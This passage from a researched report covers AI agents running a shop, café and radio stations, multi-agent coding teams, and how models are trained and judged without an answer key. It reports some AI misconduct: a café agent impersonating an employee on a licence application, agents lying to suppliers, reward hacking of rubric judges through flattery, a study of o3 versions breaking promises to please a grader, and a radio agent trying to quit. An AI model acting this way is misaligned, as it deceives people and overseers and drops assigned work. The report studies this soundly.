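The smaller loss is more likely to be right. In September a reporter from SFGate saw a balance of about $60,000 on the shop's screens, so "$62,000" may be a balance that somebody mistook for a loss. Luna's estimates also fit the smaller figure. In spring it put monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a loss of $31,500 to $41,500 over five months.

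If the rent comes out of Luna's account, it equals almost the whole loss, and sales roughly paid for everything else charged to the account. The shop may have other costs that aren't charged there. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage of just over $19 an hour would cost about $6,600 a month. Luna's estimate leaves $6,800 after rent, so little would remain for stock or for running the model.

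A stricter manager could hardly have saved the shop, though Mint reports that Time blamed the falling balance partly on Luna's leniency. The shop sells $6,000 to $8,000 a month, so it loses only about $200 to $270 in sales when it closes for a day. Luna needed to sell about twice as much. When the SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, he found no other customers, and the assortment reminded him of joke Christmas presents.

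The photo KQED published on 2 December shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21 on Luna's screen. If it is the balance, the shop has lost about $34,000 more since September. If it is total sales, the shop has taken in only about $3,300 a month since April. Either would be worse than Luna's spring estimates.

The café's latest figures are from May. It had made more than $5,700 in sales in under a month and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Andon Labs attributed the spending to setup costs, which is plausible, since napkins and gloves are cheap. The café drew between 50 and 80 customers a day, so PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) could describe it more favorably in the same week that Landymore described Mona as driving it out of business. In August, Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* still described Mona as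 running the café, so either its sales rose or Andon Labs added money.

### What the founders and the employees think

In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". A year later, Petersson predicted that AI would run whole companies and employ people, according to Dagens PS. His co-founder, Axel Backlund, told Observer he was quite sure that AI would be capable of management, and argued that focusing on failures hides how much the agents can do.

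The founders are more cautious about the present. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that they never expected the shop to make much money and doubted Luna's April promise of a profit within three months. Petersson told The New York Times that the experiment shows businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

Luna's employees describe it as a kind boss that needs a lot of help. Kaia Rivera called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Carson praised Luna's flexibility about time off and called it a "decent manager", but said it was "almost like I'm running the store". He told Time that working for an AI was "nauseating" and that he was there because he needed the work.

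These comments matter for judging Luna's autonomy. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. But if the employees quietly ignore bad instructions and remind Luna of what it has forgotten, they are doing part of the manager's job. Andon Market is supervised work by the definitions used for the ferry film, and employees do some of the supervising.

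### How an agent manages other agents

An agent that manages other agents usually splits the job, writes a brief for each sub-agent, and merges the results. Suppose the director of the ferry film wants to know which of 40 festivals accept AI films. A lead agent can give four sub-agents ten festivals each. Each sub-agent starts with only its brief in its context window. It reads dozens of pages and returns a short table, which keeps those pages out of the lead's context window. The lead then removes duplicates, checks for missing festivals, and resolves contradictions.

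Writing the brief is the hard part of delegating to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version in which the lead agent told its sub-agents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each brief needs a goal, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. The lead agent also needed rules about how many sub-agents to use, because early versions started up to 50 for simple questions.

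On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The test suited teams well. For example, one question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which sub-agents can look up company by company. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the gain may simply come from using more tokens.

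*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. It tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their answers at the end, in others they discussed the problem as equals, and in others a lead agent coordinated them.

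Teams with a lead did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On web browsing, teams of equals did only 9.2% better and teams with a lead only 0.2% better. On a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each step in that task changes which materials are available for the next one, so the agents had to keep updating each other, which used tokens that a single agent could have spent on planning.

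Team structure also affected how mistakes spread. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a lead checked their work. But a lead can only catch mistakes it recognizes, and Project Vend's AI chief executive was probably too similar to the shopkeeper to catch its mistakes reliably.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent could score about 45% on a task. They tested models from late 2025, so the threshold may differ for current ones. If it roughly holds, teams will become less necessary for tasks of a fixed difficulty as models improve, and will be most useful on jobs too large for one agent.

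The other reason to use a team is to save time, and the sequential part of the job limits that too. If a fifth of a job has to be done in order and the rest divides perfectly among eight agents, the job takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.3 of the original time. Even with unlimited agents, it would take at least a fifth of the original time.

### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Software projects contain both kinds of work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

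Each agent worked without a lead agent. It picked a problem, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, fixed it, and merged its changes with theirs. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

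Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler, GCC, handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could again work on different bugs at the same time. This was probably the most important management decision in the project. The agents wrote the code without step-by-step supervision, but a person designed the tests and reorganized the work when it stalled.

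The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting up Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. New features often broke old ones towards the end of the project.

The company Cursor had less success with a team of equals. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reports that 20 agents sharing one task list slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. They also avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which each focus on finishing one task. With this structure, agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Line count is a poor measure of quality, but the new structure evidently helped the agents make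 progress again.

### Authority, trust and employment law

Both kinds of management require the agent to divide work, explain it and check the result. Checking is much easier with software. A compiler either passes a test or fails it, and the test runs again after every change, so no one has to remember a policy. Luna had no such test for attendance. A simple program that compared each opening time with the schedule and alerted Luna after the third late arrival would probably have helped more than a stronger model.

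A lead agent has complete authority over its sub-agents. It can stop one halfway through a task, start a fresh copy with a better brief, and discard the work of both. Luna's authority over people depended on Andon Labs, which made the final decision on dismissals, and on the employees' willingness to cooperate. Human staff can also correct a bad instruction using knowledge the manager lacks, as the baristas did with the eggs. A sub-agent that knows only its brief is more likely to follow the instruction.

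Mistakes with people are harder to undo than mistakes with other agents, because they can damage trust. If a lead agent sends one sub-agent's notes to all the others, it only wastes some tokens. But when Luna posted a salary where colleagues could read it, deleting the message couldn't make them forget it. Agents also need to be honest with people. Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it thought officials would prioritise a person.

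The law treats managing people differently from managing sub-agents, since a sub-agent has no contract, wages or right to rest. Andon Labs is the legal employer of Luna's staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs arrange the worker's payment, according to bzh.life. The company would also have been legally responsible for an illegal month without days off, an unjustified pay gap or a wrongful dismissal.

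Lawmakers have begun to restrict how employers use AI in such decisions. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Colorado had passed a law on harm to employees from AI and that California was considering bills of its own. California's governor vetoed one of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, that October. Even without such laws, an employer can't easily escape responsibility for a decision by blaming an agent, just as Air Canada couldn't by blaming its chatbot.

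Inside a company, it can still become unclear who is responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly a third of the managers in a Boston Consulting Group study presented AI as a teammate or employee, and that human staff were more likely to blame such AI "employees" for mistakes. If Luna is above Carson on the organization chart, he may reasonably assume that Luna is responsible for the schedule. But only a person at Andon Labs can be held accountable when nobody turns up on opening day.

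Guaranteed pay protects the workers, but neither trial therefore shows how an agent would treat staff whose wages it could cut. Luna's leniency did not reduce its employees' pay. Petersson worries that agents may become less lenient as developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him telling Inc. that models are trained to be "more ruthless and follow goals". An agent told that only its bank balance matters, like those that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, might well start to spend less on its staff.

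## Judging quality when there is no answer key

The agents that wrote a C compiler could test their work at any moment. Developers can use such tests both to train a model and to check its output, which is probably the main reason agents have improved faster at code than at film-making. A film or a product idea has no such test, so developers rely on human opinions, or on an AI model that predicts them. Models learn a good deal from these substitutes, but they also learn to exploit errors in them.

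### Training on work that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task several times, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. For example, the model might make eight attempts to repair a booking form. A program tests each form and gives a reward of 1 if everything works and 0 if anything fails.

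Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the next step in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. The software compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failed one about −0.6. The software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. It keeps each adjustment small and moves on to the next task.

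If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many tasks at the right difficulty, which programs can also help provide. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) used a program to adjust the difficulty as the model improved. As a result, 86% of groups of attempts contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% with a fixed set of examples.

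A program can grade millions of attempts cheaply and consistently, and confident wording doesn't affect the grade. It can also check work that its developers couldn't have done, so human ability doesn't limit how far the training can go.

### Learning from human preferences

The oldest substitute for a program that checks answers is human preference data. People look at two stories or pictures and choose the better one. A model in training makes far too many attempts for people to rate them all, so developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate new work. They then train the main model to score well with the reward model.

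The main model eventually learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) shows this in image generation. One image generator learned to add unnatural lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much contrast. With a different reward model, the same training method produced darker pictures with busy textures and blurred edges.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. Training directly on Opus's scores improved the stories by 39 points out of 100. When a copy of the small model graded the stories instead, they achieved only 8% of that gain and began to get worse within a few hundred training steps.

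Human preferences are also inconsistent. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), two ratings of the same pair of AI videos agreed only 59.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But when one video had a deliberate defect, people identified the better video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the defect, and outscored the best reward model on every type of defect. So people can provide a clear training signal about defects, but a much weaker one about which of two competent videos is better.

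### Rubrics and AI judges

When developers train a model with a rubric, a second AI model, the judge, checks whether the work meets each requirement. Each requirement is worth a set number of points, and the reward is the share of the total points that the work earns. The ferry film's rubric might give five points for an ending in which the pilot's daughter visits and forgives him, three for a consistent uniform and two for a running time of twelve minutes. A film that meets only the last two requirements gets a reward of 0.5.

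An agent can exploit this rubric if the judge is too lenient, for example by having the daughter visit but forgive no one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that the most common such error was giving credit for half of a two-part requirement. They used a weak judge to train a model to answer medical questions, and had three stronger models check the credit the judge gave. The share of newly credited items that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

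The rubric may also leave something out. The ferry film's rubric, for example, has no criterion that the film shouldn't be boring. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the better judge, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric but the original model's when they didn't. The trained model covered more points but was less accurate and less concise.

Models can game verifiable rewards too, usually by exploiting a rule in the checking program, but the tricks that work on AI judges are harder to spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness. One way to detect them is to have a stronger judge from another developer grade the same work, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger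 judge's don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge.

Without a rubric, a judge picks the work it predicts people would prefer. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the story people preferred out of four. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, succeeded 66.3% of the time, and newer models may well do better. Existing reward models also tended to rate AI-written stories above human ones, so a writing model trained with them would learn to sound more like an AI.

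### The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an agent. The agent opened both deliverables in real software, inspected them as a client would and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. Its developers tuned a single threshold so that the agent accepted about as much of four older models' work as the human evaluators had, then used it to judge two newer models.

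| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

These percentages mean that, across 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 deliverables that the judge accepted, or almost two thirds.

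The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge like this can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not whether a client could use the new model's work.

The Center for AI Safety says that judging a project takes the same software skills as doing it. For example, a judge that can't reliably open and inspect 3D files would see only GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture and miss the poor 3D model behind it.

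Tuning the threshold on older models probably made this worse. Many of their failures were obvious, such as empty files and videos that stopped after eight seconds, so a judge could match the human acceptance rate without detecting subtler faults. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the judge wrongly accepts their more polished work as professional.

Automated judges should improve as agents get better at using software. Checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, opening a 3D file takes less skill than modelling a bathroom. On work that a model can read directly, automated judges may already be close to human experts. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

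### Workers and critics

The same kind of judge can help an agent while it works. The Center for AI Safety found that agents usually overrate their own output, so it added a critic to the July 2026 runs. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The worker then revises its draft, and the two repeat this until the critic approves the draft or the budget runs out. The Center reports that the loop improved the results and made extra spending more useful, but it doesn't give a separate figure for the gain.

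How much a critic helps depends on whether it catches faults that the worker misses. Suppose a draft has 100 faults and the worker overlooks 30 of them. A critic that also overlooks 30% of faults, but independently of the worker, would miss about nine of those 30. A critic that overlooks the same faults as the worker would miss all 30.

A model that critiques another model's work is likely to share some of its errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so switching to a better critic may help less than one would expect. The paper also cites earlier findings that models favour their own output and tend to become less accurate when they correct themselves without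 outside information.

A critic can get outside information by running an ordinary program. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) found that recalculating a spreadsheet in LibreOffice, a free office suite, gave most of the benefit of much more elaborate checking systems. A program could measure the ferry film's running time and compare its subtitles with the script, but for the reunion the critic has only its own judgment.

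### When the critic can't see the fault

An AI critic has to see what is in a picture before it can judge it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer closely related versions of a question correctly in repeated attempts.

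Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. The questions were chosen from those that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for everyday pictures. Still, a critic reviewing 1,350 shots has many chances to miss something, and thinking for longer may not help it notice visual details such as a button missing from the pilot's clothes.

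Watching the result of an action doesn't solve the problem either. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive visual puzzles, and misreading the scene caused 57.1% of their failures. In tasks where the model could see the effect of each move before making the next, misreading still caused 48 of 63 failures. An agent that revises a 3D model from screenshots could fail the same way, by misjudging whether its last change worked.

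A critic from a different developer helps only if it sees better. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the first eight models tested all got the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions wrong in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra was not among those eight.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will rate highly. Its behaviour then depends on those predictions, even if its developers want something else.

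In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents in which a grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

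A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The model also sided with the grader more and more on average across 14 coding tests, although the trend varied by test.

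OpenAI didn't release these versions, and ordinary safety training might reduce the effect. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training examples alone would remove it. During training, a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that cares about the user.

The risk that a model learns to please its graders matters most in creative and managerial work, because the graders there are weakest. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often fails to understand what the user wanted. The testers at Every also called it a step back for writing. These impressions don't show that training on AI judges caused the problem, but a model that had learned to please graders would probably leave a similar one.

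### What training on taste has achieved

Despite these problems, training on human taste has produced improvements. Choubey and colleagues used it for web pages and checked the reward unusually carefully. They considered 16 measurements of a finished page and kept one only if it agreed with professional designers on at least 85% of pairs and held up against pages built to exploit it. For example, a measure of consistent spacing would give a high score to a page whose gaps were all the same size, so the reward needed another measure to penalize that.

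Seven of the 16 measurements passed, including text contrast, spacing and consistent buttons, as did six of the ten rubric categories. Most measures of composition, meaning how the parts of a page work together, did not pass. Designers preferred the trained small model's pages to the untrained model's in 60% of 400 comparisons. But the small model's pages also became slightly more alike after training, perhaps because the judges rewarded safe, average designs. A better prompt that asked for a definite style made the untrained model's pages more varied.

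*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* also describes a fix for the story judge that stopped working after a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton regularly paused training, had the expert critique new stories, and retrained the judge on the critiques. This recovered about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert readings than training on the expert directly. The critiques were important because a judge trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 steps.

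Human readers have confirmed some improvements in scripts. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) had a system learn a set of writing skills from novels and use them to write short dramas. Five readers, including two co-authors, preferred the results to scripts written without those skills in 49 of 75 comparisons. A professional screenwriter preferred the system's scripts to the human originals in 9 of 15 comparisons. Fifteen comparisons are too few to show that the system's scripts were better, but a few years ago it would have been surprising if they had come close.

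*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) trained an agent with an AI judge that used a different rubric for each type of video. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 600 pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 59.4% agreement between human ratings in *IsoVRBench*, because a majority is more consistent than one rater and the pairs in *VideoGen-Agent* probably differed more clearly, for example in whether the video matched the request.

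### Whether enough verdicts can teach taste and business sense

Optimists expect that models can learn taste, like other skills, from enough examples. After GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, a test of taste in choosing experiments, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz doubted that "research taste" would hold back AI research. Mowshowitz suspects that the test mostly measures experimental design, and notes that the writer Gwern found serious problems with it.

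Tong and colleagues have stronger evidence. They used citations to judge papers, so they didn't need to collect new ratings. They trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair would be cited more. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it reached 83.1% on papers published after the training period. Xia and colleagues similarly trained a model to judge stories, using about 100,000 pairs, some of them based on how many people had read each story. It picked the preferred story 75% of the time. Film-makers could use viewing figures in the same way.

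However, predicting which work will succeed is easier than producing it. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose research ideas, but they relied on AI judges to decide whether the ideas were better. Citations and viewing figures measure popularity, which depends partly on fashion and publicity. A model that learns from them may get better at producing work like what was popular in the past.

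Sceptics argue that human verdicts are too noisy, expensive and slow. Noise is the easiest problem to overcome. If one video in each pair really is better, and viewers make independent mistakes, 59.4% agreement implies that each viewer is right about 72% of the time. The majority of 15 viewers would then be right about 96% of the time. But if viewers disagree because they like different things, adding more of them only measures their average taste.

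Expert verdicts cost more to collect for longer works. Ye and Benton's figures imply that about 7,500 expert readings were enough for most of the gain in stories. At ten minutes each, that is 1,250 hours, or $62,500 at $50 an hour, which any large AI company could afford. If experts watched 90-minute films and spent ten minutes commenting on each, the same number of verdicts would take 12,500 hours, and generating the films would cost about $20 million at $2,700 each. Films may need more verdicts than stories, or fewer if the agent has already learned from short scenes. Developers will therefore probably teach models what makes a good shot well before they can teach them what makes a good film.

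Market results are slow and noisy because most visitors buy nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 sold to about 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements. A reliable test of whether a new page would raise that to 2.5% would need roughly 5,000 visitors for each version. Fable spent about $2.60 per click in total, so the 10,000 visitors would cost around $26,000. A large online shop already has the visitors and can run many such tests a week, so models could learn to design pages and advertisements from its data.

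Deciding which business to start is much harder to learn from results, because the outcome arrives months later and depends on many other decisions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to compare repeated attempts at a task that begin the same way and then diverge, using the later results to estimate which direction was better. This works for software and simulations, which an agent can run again from the same point, but not for a real company.

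## Remembering and learning over months of work

An agent that manages a real company has only one history to learn from, because nobody can rerun the company, and it can't fit much of that history in its context window. In Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, a model generates 60 to 100 million tokens in a year, or roughly 160,000 to 270,000 per simulated day. A leading model's context window holds about one million tokens, enough for four to six days. But according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the simulation's scaffold starts trimming older material at 69,000 tokens, less than half a day's output.

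The best agents still run the machine profitably for the whole year, so the job evidently doesn't require remembering most of that year. In jobs that require more, an agent may have to recall a fact such as a supplier's price, stick to a plan for months, or get better with practice, as a shopkeeper does in her first year. By the end of 2026, agents were good at recalling facts from a well-kept record and fairly good at sticking to a plan when the work gave them clear feedback, but they had only begun to improve with practice.

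### Ways of keeping a record

The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction, in which the model summarises the session and the scaffold replaces the old text with the summary. A summary tends to keep decisions and lose the reasons for them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, complains that Anthropic's coding agent often undid improvements they had worked out together, because the explanation was missing from the summary. In the ferry film, a summary might record that one scene takes place in heavy rain but not that the director wanted the rain to hide a badly generated crowd. If an agent later removed the rain, the crowd would be visible again.

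These losses add up. At one summary every 250,000 tokens, a year of the vending simulation would need 240 to 400 summaries. If each summary kept 99% of the details that will matter later and lost the rest at random, only 2% to 9% of the first day's details would survive the year. A good summary keeps details that are clearly useful, so a supplier's address should last, but details whose importance becomes clear only months later are most at risk.

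Notes in files avoid this gradual degradation because the agent can reread the original wording. But the agent has to decide at the time what to write down, and most agents in the startup simulation YC-Bench never noted which clients were dishonest.

Searching old sessions can recover what the notes missed. OpenAI introduced note-keeping and search together in its coding product, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra, which can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for details such as a requirement or a test result. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. But an agent has to suspect there is something to find before it will search. Luna, for example, looked up its shop's attendance policy only after a person asked.

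A database is better for facts that change, such as stock levels. It would probably have prevented many of the café's repeat orders. But it can't hold anything that nobody made a field for, such as why the regulars dislike a new brand of coffee.

All these remedies leave the model unchanged. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The model retains what it learned in training and can learn within a session, but what it learns there doesn't change its weights. Developers could retrain it on its own work, and the essay argues that methods for this may be closer than people assume. Retraining suits skills better than facts, since a model trained on a year of invoices may still misquote one. It can also weaken old abilities, and it complicates safety work, much of which assumes fixed weights.

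Models have become much better at finding information in a full context window. One of OpenAI's tests hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. In conversations of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Holding to a plan

An agent can fail to follow its plan even when the plan is in its context. Petersson found no clear link between the first vending machine agents' breakdowns and a full context window. The best models now perform steadily for a simulated year. They are helped by sales figures that reveal a bad price the next day, whereas an agent running a radio station gets far less feedback.

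In Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), four AI models each got a radio station and $20, enough to buy a few songs. After that, the stations had to earn their own money. The agents chose the music, talked between songs, answered listeners and looked for sponsors. The experiment lasted six months according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, and five according to The Indian Express's *Can AI replace radio hosts?*. The Indian Express article also describes how differently the stations developed.

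| Station | Model in May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Took up labour unions, questioned its own working conditions and tried to quit |
| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | Behaved well and said little of interest between songs |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sounded the most human, but went from a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people straight into the pop song "Timber" |
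| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok 4.3 | Struggled the most and eventually went silent |

The stations made only a couple of hundred dollars, which the agents spent on more songs. One station repeated a single phrase for 84 days.

A language model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, so an agent that rereads its own recent broadcasts may become more likely to repeat them. This could explain 84 days of the same phrase, which probably didn't come from forgetting, and a longer memory could make the repetition worse. Claude drifted in a different way when it tried to quit, arguing that no audience needed the show. That may well have been true, but its instructions were to turn a profit.

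Each model ran only one station, so the differences between stations may be weak evidence about the models. Andon Labs probably also replaced some models during the experiment, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 seem too recent to have been on air from the start. The experiment does show how long an agent can keep doing something pointless when nothing in its work prompts it to stop. An owner who listened for ten minutes a week would have noticed, so this kind of drift matters much more in unassisted work than in supervised work.

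Agents can stay on course for weeks when the work itself stores their progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart. An agent that has lost track of a program can read the code and run it to work out what to do next, but an agent running a radio station can't rely on past broadcasts in the same way.

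### Getting better with practice

Over months of work, an agent should get better at its job as well as keep good notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has agents play a complicated board game repeatedly to test whether they improve. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training, and it involves very little spatial reasoning. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours.

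An agent normally plays ten games. It knows that only the last two count, and its score is the better of those two. It can read the rulebook and keep notes. The notes are its only way to retain specific information when the scaffold summarises its context.

In July, the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's score of 20.

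The agents' main mistake was tactical. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so their days lasted about eight rounds, compared with 15 for the expert. The agents also experimented very little with different decks. There are 32 basic deck types, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, but every model played the type it used most in at least half of its practice games.

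Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide containing everything an experienced player could think of. With it, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Poor note-taking was therefore only part of the problem, because the agents had trouble playing well even with excellent notes written by someone else.

Later models did better. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its potential. The best of the 13 people who completed the test had used the same trick as Astra. Epoch AI calls the approach legitimate but has since banned the card, because it wants to measure learning across the whole game. The perfect scores don't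 show whether Astra discovered the trick by playing or by reading the cards carefully.

A better measure is the learning score, which is what an agent achieves with ten games minus what it achieves with only two, both of which count. In July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models had gained two to three. These gains reflect real learning from notes, and they appeared within a single generation of models. The learning seems to level off early, since letting agents play 18 games added little, whereas a person may need dozens to master the game.

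The setup may still understate what agents can learn. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure. That makes sense for a test, but an employer has no such reason to leave the step out, and adding it to the scaffold might get more out of the same model.

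Keeping more of their past games in context didn't reliably help the models. In August, Epoch AI compared summarising at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it summarised earlier, Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher and Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's score hardly changed. Only Claude Fable 5 did clearly better with the fuller window, by 11.9 points.

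ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives a more optimistic picture of learning within one long task. Agents worked for up to 72 hours, and their average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. One proposed explanation is that solving one problem lets an agent tackle neighbouring ones, until few are left. ByteDance Seed also found that the speed of learning doubled about every three months across generations of models. But scores can rise during a long run because the agent has more time to work, so these results are weaker evidence of improvement from practice than Epoch AI's comparison.

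### Whether continual learning is the missing ability

Continual learning means continuing to gain knowledge and skill after training ends. Patel argues that its absence is the main reason companies can't use AI models as employees. He spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models about five out of ten at jobs such as choosing clips. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing small things about his audience and their own work, and he had no comparable way to improve a model.

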